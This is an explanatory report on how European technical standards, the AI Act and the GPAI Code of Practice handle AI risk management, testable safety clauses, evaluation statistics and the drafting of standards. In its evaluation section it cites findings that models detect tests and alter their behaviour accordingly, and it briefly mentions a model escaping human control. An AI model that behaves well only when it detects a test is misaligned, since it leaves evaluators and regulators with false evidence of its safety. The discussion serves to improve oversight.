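# Technical standards for AI safety and their role in giving effect to voluntary codes

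## What laws, codes and technical standards each do for AI safety

A technical standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets requirements, methods or definitions for repeated use. Engineers have long relied on standards for lifts and pressure vessels, and committees in Europe and elsewhere are now writing them for artificial intelligence (AI). Standards for AI safety describe how a developer should assess risks, keep records, test a system or protect it from attack. Following them is normally voluntary. They matter because laws and voluntary codes on AI mostly state what developers must achieve, in terms such as "acceptable" risk, and leave open how to achieve it and how an outsider could check. Under the European Union (EU) AI Act of 2024, a company that follows an approved standard gains some legal protection.

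### One duty in three texts

The AI Act, for example, requires the provider of an AI system it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, to manage the system's risks. The provider is the company or other body that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the current wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must run a risk management process over the system's whole life. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate the risks that may emerge in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, take account of what it learns from monitoring the system after sale, and adopt measures in response. The provider should design out risks where technically feasible, control those it cannot design out, and give the organisations using the system the information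 they need. The risk that remains, called the residual risk, must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed beforehand.

Article 9 does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable, and it sets no metric or threshold. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, use the same phrase about acceptable risk to illustrate what a standard could add. A standard could specify to whom the risk must be acceptable, what mix of experts should judge this, when they should consult the people affected, and which techniques are suitable for estimating residual risk in a given situation. It could also include checklists of hazards that any competent practitioner would know.

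The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the GPAI Code) covers similar ground for a different group of companies. One chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Signatories promise to adopt a written safety framework and to take four steps before releasing a model. They identify the model's "systemic" risks (the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models), analyse each one, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and repeat the process.

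The framework must set out the company's criteria for acceptable risk in tiers, justify them, and outline the safeguards for each tier. It must also estimate when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. This gives a regulator much more to read than Article 9 alone would, but the company still decides which risks are acceptable.

The corresponding standard exists only as a draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC prepared *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) to support Article 9 and released it for comment in May 2026. Its 71 pages break the duty into tasks, each with its own clause: defining management's responsibilities, specifying the competence staff need, setting criteria for acceptable risk, planning and reporting tests, verifying that protective measures work, and handling information that arrives after sale.

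The draft also defines its terms, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces the definitions. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and harm includes interference with fundamental rights as well as injury to health. A test plan is a written document that belongs in a "risk management file", the set of records that the process generates. With these definitions, an auditor can ask for specific documents. Article 9 also requires documentation but does not specify its form.

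However, the draft does not settle the central question of how much risk is acceptable. Providers must establish objective criteria, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines acceptable risk by reference to what people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society", which only loosely indicates whose acceptance counts.

Pouget and colleagues had expected this. They point out that in food safety, experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million, and a non-expert can then apply it using a laboratory result. AI systems are too varied for such a rule, and nobody has decades of experience with them. So the standard is likely to leave the judgement to providers but make it more orderly and easier to inspect. The standard's wording may still change before adoption.

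### Who writes each text, and what happens to someone who ignores it

A law is binding. In the EU, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, adopt them. A provider that violates the AI Act risks a fine, and authorities can take its product off the market.

A voluntary code is a set of commitments that organisations choose to sign or follow. Companies, governments or panels of outsiders can write one. The AI Office, the European Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the GPAI Code, and more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and elsewhere took part. In its questions and answers on the Code, the Commission stresses that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act.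 A developer can decline to sign, but the Act's duties still bind it, and it must then show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. A company that abandons a code with no law behind it may face little more than criticism.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous application, "with which compliance is not compulsory". Codes and standards are thus both voluntary, and the same sentence could appear in either. They differ in who adopts the text and by what procedure. A standards body has to seek consensus among interested parties, circulate a draft and address the comments. This is slow, but it gives a standard more authority than a few signatories can give their own promises. Ignoring a standard carries no penalty in itself, but in Europe it can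 leave a company with more to prove.

### The European division of labour since 1985

That last consequence goes back to a decision about ordinary products. By the 1980s, differing national rules were obstructing trade between European countries, and the European Community had been trying to replace them with detailed legislation for each product. The Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) limited legislation to the "essential requirements", chiefly for safety, that a product must meet before sale, and left the technical specifications to standards bodies. These standards would remain voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to the European standard met the essential requirements. A manufacturer could choose not to follow the standard, but would then have to prove that its product met those requirements.

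Lifts, pressure equipment and recreational craft came under laws of this type. The AI Act applies the same method to high-risk AI. One advantage, as Pouget and colleagues explain, is that the Act can require state-of-the-art methods without describing them. Technical experts write the description and can revise it as methods improve, without any change to the law.

The resolution required standards to guarantee quality with regard to the essential requirements. Public authorities remained responsible for safety and could contest a product or the standard it followed. Legislators had to word the essential requirements precisely enough that a certification body could apply them directly if no standard existed.

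Article 9 does not meet that last condition well, because a certifier with only the phrase "judged to be acceptable" would have to invent most of the test. The subject matter is also harder than it was in 1985, when the resolution's examples were the mechanical safety of a machine and the pollution it causes. The AI Act adds fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and the draft risk standard needs a separate annex on how a provider might set limits for interference with them. The wording of Article 9 and the harder subject matter both make the AI Act depend more on its standards than a law was meant to under the 1985 model.

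The Commission plans to revise the framework's rules on standardisation, product law and market surveillance as one package, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Product Act* page.

### Presumption of conformity

The 1985 rule that rewards those who follow a standard is called the presumption of conformity. Under the AI Act, the Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard, and a European standard written in response is called a harmonised standard. If the Commission is satisfied with the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation. From then on, anyone who follows the standard is taken to meet the legal requirements it covers, unless an authority shows otherwise.

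Suppose the Commission cites the risk management standard, and a company that sells hiring software follows it. If a national regulator doubts that the company has met Article 9, the regulator has to show that it has not. If the company had relied on its own reading of the law, it would have to persuade the regulator that its process was adequate and its residual risks acceptable, with no agreed standard to judge them by. In its FAQ on AI standards, the European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof and says companies gain legal certainty, a clear path to showing compliance and a lower risk of legal challenge. The certainty helps early on, because a company can design its product to the standard and know roughly what an inspector will look for.

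The Act's wording, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, grants the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Following the risk management standard would therefore not protect a company whose training data breached the separate rules on data quality. A standard that has not been cited brings no presumption.

The draft risk standard also offers the public limited protection, because it prescribes a process for setting risk limits but contains no limits itself. A company that followed the process correctly and set lenient limits might well still enjoy the presumption of conformity. An authority could challenge that presumption, but would have to show why it should not apply.

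### The standards bodies

Three organisations adopt European standards. CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, covers most fields, and CENELEC is its counterpart for electrical engineering. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including some outside the EU such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which is writing the standards for the AI Act. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, began in telecoms and lets companies and other organisations take part directly.

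The main international standards bodies are ISO, the International Organisation for Standardisation, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publish their AI standards jointly. European committees prefer to adopt international standards where they can, but these do not always suit the law. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation should manage its AI work. The European Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a separate European standard.

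The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US federal agency. Its best-known contribution to AI safety is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, voluntary guidance that many companies use. NIST issues such guidance itself, without needing a vote of national members.

An expert who wants to help write a European AI standard normally applies through a national body, such as DIN in Germany. National committees decide their country's comments and votes and can send members to the European working groups that draft the standards. According to Pouget and colleagues, the national bodies typically charge a participation fee, and CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts for their time. That favours people whose employers will cover the cost.

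Commenting on a finished draft is easier. During the public enquiry, a draft is open for comment and national bodies vote on it. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that any stakeholder in a member country may comment at this stage without belonging to the national body. German readers could comment on the risk management draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) listing, which offered copies from €173.40.

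### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The AI Act contains two sets of safety rules. One covers high-risk AI systems, which are either products for use in areas the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit, or AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product. The other covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which others build products. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities. A recruitment firm that builds a screening tool on another company's language model has to meet the rules for high-risk systems. The company behind the model has its own duties, which are stricter if the model is among the most capable. The Act currently presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

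The standards now in preparation support the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission has asked for them in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. One, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates and lists the delayed preparation of standards among the difficulties it addresses.

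The GPAI Code fills the role that a standard would otherwise fill for general-purpose models. Article 40 allows for harmonised standards on models as well, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Providers of new models have had to comply with their legal duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The Commission regards the Code as a practical tool comparable to a standard, but signing it, unlike meeting a harmonised standard, gives companies no presumption of conformity.

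Europe has not commissioned a harmonised standard for the dangers of the most advanced models, the part of AI safety that attracts most public concern. The experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and they offered their text as "a starting point for global standards".

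## Writing a safety promise as a requirement that can be tested

Before the GPAI Code's safety chapter could serve as the basis for a standard, someone would have to rewrite its promises as clauses that an outsider can check. An internal auditor, a certifier or a regulator would struggle to assess a promise to test models "rigorously", because two competent people could read the same test report and disagree about whether the company had kept the promise.

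A drafter can narrow the disagreement by defining terms, prescribing a process, specifying a measurement method, or setting a performance limit. Most standards combine these approaches, but each lets an assessor check something different.

### What each kind of clause lets an assessor check

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks developers to protect their models against several kinds of attacker, including "non-state external threats". Its glossary describes these as groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation and start with no access to the target. With this definition, an assessor can check whether the company planned for an attacker of that strength, and could even hire such a team to attempt an attack. Other entries in the glossary help less. "Appropriate",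 which recurs throughout the chapter, is defined as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", so the assessor still has to make much the same judgement as without the definition.

A process clause prescribes steps. For example, signatories must reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An assessor can check whether they did so from dates, documents and interviews. Complete records show that the company did the work, but its model may still be dangerous.

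A measurement clause prescribes how to obtain a number without fixing what the number must be. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, contains material for such clauses. The network, which comprises nine countries and the EU, wrote it as guidance for outside evaluators. Evaluators often adjust their prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model. The guidance recommends doing this on one set of test items and reporting results from another set they have not looked at. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. If a standard made this compulsory, an assessor could repeat the measurement and compare the results of different companies.

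A limit sets a number that the product must reach or stay below, as food law does for lead. Only a limit lets the assessor pass or fail the product itself. It is the hardest clause to write, because the number is meaningless until the drafter defines what counts as a failure and how to measure it.

### The Commission's checklist

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission how it would review the standards that support the AI Act. The Commission pointed to a checklist it had agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the consultants who usually assess draft standards.

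Three of the criteria concern how a clause is written:

- The standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Its tests should be reproducible and appropriate, so that they can show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, and should not concern a company's competence or resources.

The checklist also tells drafters to avoid interpreting the law, which may make them wary of defining a word such as "acceptable". CENELEC's drafting advice repeats the criterion about products and adds that a standard must not specify whether the manufacturer, the customer or an independent body does the conformity assessment.

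The focus on products works for lifts, because an inspector can load the cabin and test the brakes without knowing how many engineers the manufacturer employs. It works less well for the AI Act, because Article 9 requires the provider to run a process. A standard that supports Article 9 has to describe what the provider does, and the draft on risk management covers staff competence. Drafters therefore have to satisfy a checklist designed for products while supporting a law that is partly about organisations.

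In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials used the checklist to review all the drafts in progress. One of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

### Rigorous evaluation as a process clause

The checklist is useful for seeing how much drafting work remains, even though it does not apply to the GPAI Code, which is not a harmonised standard. Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires companies to evaluate their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

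Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible within the test and free from methodological errors. A company might show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and precautions to keep test items out of the training data. External validity means the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

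These definitions identify what a specialist should consider, but they leave plenty of room for arbitrary choices. The Code does not specify what sample size is "large enough", and its methods are only examples, so a company could use others.

An assessor could check some nearby passages much more easily. Appendix 3.4 suggests that members of an evaluation team might have a doctorate or three years of relevant work experience, and that 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations. But these passages concern the company's competence and resources, so under the Commission's checklist a harmonised standard would normally have to leave them out.

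Companies have tended to turn the appendix into internal procedure. METR (2025), a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, published sample text for a safety framework, with sections on qualified teams, adequate resources, the choice of suitable evaluations and the conduct of rigorous ones. A standards committee taking the same approach might write:

> *Before releasing a model, the provider shall write a test plan for each systemic risk. The plan shall list the tasks and the reasons for choosing them, the number of trials, the model version and settings, and the scoring rule. The provider shall tune its prompts on tasks that it does not use for the final result. A team that took no part in the first test shall repeat it from the plan alone. The provider shall record every run, and shall explain any difference between the two results that exceeds the margin stated in the plan.*

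This is much better than "rigorous" because the assessor can check that the plan was written before the results, that no task appears in both sets, and that a second team ran the test. But the clause doesn't stop a company from choosing easy tasks or a generous margin. A company could meet it even if its model helped with every cyberattack in the test, as long as the second team found the same thing.

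### Rigorous evaluation as a limit

To write a limit, the committee has to choose a behaviour and a number. Suppose it is concerned about models that help with cyberattacks:

> *With the safeguards it will have on release, the model shall assist with fewer than 5% of requests drawn at random from the reference set of prohibited requests. The provider shall demonstrate this at 95% confidence, using the method in the annex.*

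The company now has to run a test strong enough to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more. The words "at 95% confidence" mean that a model with a true failure rate of 5% or more would pass at most one time in twenty.

If a model fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a 5% failure rate with 95% confidence, the company needs the smallest *n* for which 0.95^*n* is no more than 0.05, which is 59 trials without a failure. For a 1% failure rate, it needs 299. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean trials needed is about three divided by the failure rate.

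| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Testing a model on 299 short questions is cheap, but 299 trials would be expensive if each were a long task for an AI agent or an experiment with human volunteers. A 1% limit is also loose for a widely used product. If users made a million prohibited requests, a model could assist with nearly 10,000 of them and stay within the limit. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, so this kind of testing cannot by itself establish that a catastrophic failure is rare enough.

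Small tests can also fail good models. A model that fails 1% of the time is well inside the 5% limit, yet it has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. The committee could allow one failure in 93 trials, but it would have to fix that rule before the test began. Otherwise a company could keep testing until it got a run with no failures. If a company repeats the 59-trial test 14 times, a model with a true failure rate of 5% has about an even chance of passing at least once. The clause would therefore have to require the company to disclose every attempt. The Code already requires companies to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding a systemic risk.

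The test requests also need to be chosen independently. If a company puts one request to the model 59 times, it learns only about that request. To learn about the whole reference set, it has to draw 59 requests from the set at random. Testing 59 slight rewordings of one request would be closer to repeating that request than to sampling the set.

### What a passing score leaves open

The arithmetic applies only to the tasks someone has chosen for the reference set. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score rather than what they wanted to know. A model may also have seen the tasks during training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not encountered and will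 begin with models that handle images as well as text.

Secret tasks prevent memorisation, but they do not guarantee relevance. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another recent NIST proposal, a draft four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives. These tests may be more relevant to each user, but it is harder to set one limit for all of them.

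Results also depend on elicitation, which is how hard the evaluator tries to bring out a model's abilities. An evaluator who makes little effort can make a dangerous model look safe. A model that solves a hacking task on 20% of attempts would score 67% if the evaluator gave it five independent attempts and counted any success. Better tools, more computing time or extra training can raise the score further.

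Appendix 3.2 of the Code is meant to prevent this by requiring companies to match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. An assessor would have to estimate what those people can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported with this requirement. The reported measures included flexible limits on the length of a model's work in cyber tests, and results based on five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A standard could prescribe such settings, though they would need revising as elicitation techniques improved.

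Some models can also detect when they are being tested. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report as finding that models "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly". If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, 3,000 trials without a failure are no better evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use than 59.

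Under the network's guidance, evaluators should report any case in which a model mentions that it may be under evaluation. The guidance also notes that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is an open research problem. A committee could require the reporting today, but it could not yet write a test for awareness that a model doesn't mention.

Finally, companies change their models after testing them. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a company must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. If this is because the company deliberately changed the model, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change. The company makes the first judgement about whether a change undermines its safety case.

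A drafter who wanted a firmer rule could either require 299 new trials after every change or list the changes that require a new test. The first option would be burdensome for models that companies adjust often. The list would have to include changes to how a company runs the model because, as the network points out, compressing a model to save computing power or misconfiguring its software can alter its behaviour without retraining.

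### How repeatable evaluations are

A limit is useful only if two competent testers get roughly the same result. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that small tests often don't meet this condition, and that repeating them partly solves the problem.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four language models on about 225 prompts from an existing safety benchmark. Each model first answered each prompt three times at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from its answers. In this test, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures.

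Broadwater then collected up to 100 answers to each prompt. Failures appeared on many prompts that had looked safe, and most estimates settled only after 20 to 50 answers. Some models failed up to twice as often as others with similar scores on the short test. In a preliminary experiment, one small model failed about 5.5% of the time even at temperature zero.

The exact figures probably do not apply to today's leading models, since the study used small or older ones. The comparison between models also matches a score per prompt against a failure rate per answer, which are different measures. But the pattern matters for the arithmetic above, because a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures in the short test. A company that repeated a few prompts that rarely cause failures could collect 59 clean answers without learning much.

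*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs of a safety benchmark on a model and on a version with additional training. Scores for the same model varied enough between runs that the choice of run could change a researcher's conclusion, and they generally varied more after the additional training. This is a problem for a rule that requires retesting after an update, because the retest may be less stable than the original test.

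*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports larger swings. On one benchmark, researchers measured the difference in score between two test conditions, then repeated the comparison unchanged. The difference typically moved by 14.4 percentage points between repetitions, and by 32.7 in the worst case. The researchers did not publish the figures from their first test runs because readers tend to treat any published figure as a statement about the model.

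Part of the variation comes from the grader. Evaluators often use a second AI model to judge the answers, since people are slow and expensive. *Beyond Leaderboards* describes one such judge that changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when it graded them again at temperature zero. Automated and human graders may also disagree because they see a task and its context differently, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026), which jointly tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data during 12 routine office and web tasks.

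Grading errors especially distort the results of a test that allows no failures. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as unsafe, a model that never gives an unsafe answer would have only a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test. A grader that overlooks unsafe answers would pass models that should fail. A standard that limits a model's failures would therefore also need to limit the grader's error rate.

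There is encouraging evidence that averaging repeated runs makes safety scores more reliable. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) examined a tool that scores the safety of models from 0 to 100. For models with their safety training intact, a single run differed from the ten-run average by a mean of 8.3 points, while the average of nine runs differed by only 0.9. Some of that improvement arises because the ten-run average includes the runs being compared with it. Even so, a committee could reasonably require ten runs where companies now report one.

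*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents resist attacks, also found stable totals. Its researchers ran 60 of their 155 cases three times, and in 27 of 30 risk categories the number of successful attacks varied by at most one. But each category had only about two of these cases, so a change of one could move its failure rate by 50 percentage points. The researchers do not treat the category results as precise rankings. The overall failure rate is therefore a better candidate for a limit than the category rates.

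NIST has applied a more elaborate statistical model to results from 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. Random variation is therefore fairly tractable. Evaluators can run more trials, report the uncertainty and check their graders against human judgements.

Showing that a test measures the danger that concerns people is much harder. The network's guidance mainly covers automated tests of ability. It leaves out adversarial attacks on safeguards, tests of what a model tends to do, and studies of whether a model helps people carry out a task better than an internet search would. It also refers readers elsewhere for most of the problems specific to testing agents. The Code lists adversarial testing and studies of human performance among the methods for assessing systemic risks, so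 the governments' shared guidance does not cover some of the methods the Code names.

### Whether it is too early for limits

The GPAI Code's drafters moved away from numerical targets. They had earlier considered key performance indicators (KPIs), which are specific targets for judging whether a company has kept a commitment, but the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained none. It strengthened the reporting commitments instead and indicated that KPIs were not expected in the final version.

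Industry critics had argued that detailed commitments would lock in methods that were changing quickly. They objected, for example, to a proposal that companies commit a specific percentage of their engineering hours. That proposal would have measured effort, which is a poor guide to safety, but the argument also applies to limits on a model's behaviour. If a committee chose a test today, developers would have a reason to train their models to pass it, and the test could soon stop distinguishing safe models from dangerous ones. Standards take a long time to revise, so if meeting one also brought legal protection, companies could keep relying on a limit that specialists no longer trusted.

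The state of measurement supports this view. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". When the same comparison can move by 14 points on a repeat, whether a company meets a 5% limit may depend on luck. The immaturity of measurement is also one reason the standards are late.

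Critics reply that process-only standards certify paperwork. Under the Code, for example, each company sets its own risk tiers and an "appropriate" safety margin, so two companies could get the same score on the same test, make opposite decisions about release, and both comply. An assessor could confirm that each had justified its decision, but would have no agreed basis for saying that one of them was wrong.

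The problem may be worst for the claims that matter most. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, outsiders can reproduce a claim about a benchmark score more easily than a claim that a model is safe enough to release. A developer could earn a certificate under a process standard without making its safety claims any easier to reproduce.

Both sides have a point, but they tend to have different risks in mind. A limit is already feasible for some behaviour, such as a model's response to a defined set of prohibited requests, where trials are cheap and a grader can usually recognise a failure. This would be a minimum requirement, and meeting it would not show that the model was safe in general. There is no comparable limit for the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes human control. Specialists do not agree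 on which tasks to test, and nobody knows enough to justify a precise number.

That is a weaker argument against prescribing how companies measure. A standard could already require them to fix the number of trials in advance, keep the final test items separate, disclose every run, check automated graders against human graders and state the uncertainty of each result. These requirements would come closer to meeting the Commission's demand for reproducible tests than a general duty to be rigorous would. They would also make it possible to compare companies that had chosen different tiers, and the results would help a later committee choose limits.

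The methods would need regular revision. In the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter asked for a review on a fixed cycle, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Between reviews, companies would still choose their own thresholds, but a company that based a claim of a failure rate below 1% on a test without failures would need at least 299 trials.

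## Commissioning and drafting a European AI standard

The European Commission sets the subjects and deadlines for European standards on high-risk AI in a formal decision called a standardisation request. CEN and CENELEC draft the standards through their joint committee, JTC 21, and send them to the Commission for approval. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings and give advice, but they have no vote. The committee does not publish its minutes or the names of its members, which led to a complaint that the European Ombudsman decided in November 2026.

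### What a request must contain

Regulation 1025/2012 allows the Commission to ask one or more of the three European standards bodies for a standard. The request must set a deadline and state the requirements that the standard's content must meet. Before issuing it, the Commission consults the standards bodies, the member states, and the organisations that receive EU funding to represent small companies, consumers, workers and environmental interests. The standards bodies are private organisations and have one month to accept or refuse the request.

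Article 40 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires the Commission to specify that the standards must be clear, and consistent with those for products already under EU safety law, such as machinery. Under the AI request, CEN and CENELEC must report every six months and must describe how they have helped small companies and "societal stakeholders" to take part, as the European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026.

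The European Files, a policy magazine, lists the ten areas that the May 2023 request covered. Each corresponds to an article of the Act as it later passed.

| Area | Article | What the provider has to do, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks over the system's whole life |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias |
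| Record keeping | 12 | Build in automatic logging of events |
| Transparency | 13 | Give the organisations using the system the instructions they need to interpret its output |
| Human oversight | 14 | Design the system so that people can monitor, override or stop it |
| Accuracy | 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it |
| Robustness | 15 | Make the system resilient to errors and faults |
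| Cybersecurity | 15 | Protect the system against attempts to manipulate it |
| Quality management | 17 | Keep written policies and procedures that ensure compliance with the Act |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Establish before sale that the system meets the requirements |

In some of these areas, the committee has to make decisions that are not purely technical. Which events a system should log is largely an engineering question, but deciding when training data represent older job applicants well enough is partly a decision about discrimination. In her letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how companies should design and use high-risk systems.

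The consumer group BEUC, in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), noted that the European standardisation system had produced more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades, but called it "ill-equipped" for newer challenges such as the risks that AI poses to consumers. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, see an important role for standards in encouraging best practices in AI governance, which is a more modest task than deciding how far an AI system may interfere with someone's rights.

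When Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked whether it was risky to leave fundamental rights to private bodies, the European Commission (2025) replied that including such rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge" for the drafting of harmonised standards.

### The 2023 request and its 2025 replacement

The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* dates from December 2022, when the Parliament and the Council were still working on the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The Commission sent the final request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, and they accepted it. The early start gave JTC 21 more time, but its experts had to draft standards for articles that legislators could still change.

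The Act became law in 2024. In June 2025, when the standards were already late, the Commission repealed its first request for them and issued a second.

The European Commission's 2023 request supported "Union policy on artificial intelligence" and, according to its 2025 request, addressed the key technical areas covered by the proposed AI Act. The 2025 request supports the Act itself, and its title limits it to high-risk AI systems. JTC 21 experts and the officials who will decide whether to cite the standard can now compare draft clauses with the Act's final articles.

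The subjects of the request changed much less. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said the second request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. It probably left out Article 9 by mistake, because the same reply lists the risk management standard among the main standards that answer the request. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, an earlier version of the 2025 text, refers to Articles 9 to 15 when explaining the presumption of conformity. JTC 21 continued its work through the change without having to start again.

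Neither request covers general-purpose models. The 2021 proposal had no separate chapter on them, so the Commission had little basis for including them in 2023. By June 2025 the Act had such a chapter, but the Commission still limited the new request to high-risk systems.

### Adopting an international standard or writing a new one

For each area in a request, the committee has to decide whether a suitable text already exists. Adopting an ISO/IEC standard is usually quicker than drafting a new one, and a company that sells in both Europe and Japan can then work from one document. The committee can also adopt an international text with European changes, though requirements are then less uniform across markets. A new standard can follow the Act article by article, but it takes longer to write, and companies may have to satisfy two overlapping documents.

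The Act leaves open whether to adopt international standards or write new European ones. Under the 2024 wording of Article 40, participants in standardisation are to consider existing international standards that are consistent with the EU's values, fundamental rights and interests. JTC 21 has itself written much of the material for the Act, in a series of standards that The European Files calls "homegrown".

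Adoption looked most attractive for quality management. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it sets how an organisation must run its processes, not what its product must achieve. Article 17 of the Act also concerns processes, and companies could already obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The Commission examined whether the standard could cover Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable, citing two "foundational differences": "risk" means different things in the two texts, and their management systems have different overall objectives.

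The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman does not explain the difference over risk, but the definitions suggest what the Commission had in mind. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO/IEC 42001, like other ISO management system standards, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and an effect can be positive or negative.

Under the Act's definition of risk, a company whose hiring software may rank older applicants too low has to assess how likely applicants are to suffer discrimination and how serious that would be. Under the ISO definition, it could instead assess how uncertain events might affect its own objectives. Its list of risks might include a lawsuit, the loss of a large customer, and even the chance that the product sells better than planned. If few applicants discovered the problem, the risk to the company could be low while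 the risk to applicants remained high.

ISO/IEC 42001 does require an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and societies, and a conscientious company could use it to find and correct the bias in its software. But the organisation sets its own objectives and risk criteria, so a regulator could not infer from a certificate that the company had made preventing harm to applicants its first priority.

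ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 of the AI Act have different objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 helps any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI to manage that work responsibly. An organisation can follow it in any country, including one with no authority that takes reports of serious incidents. Article 17 applies only to providers of high-risk systems. Their quality management system must ensure compliance with the Act and cover, among other things, a strategy for regulatory compliance, monitoring of the product after sale, and the reporting of serious incidents to authorities.

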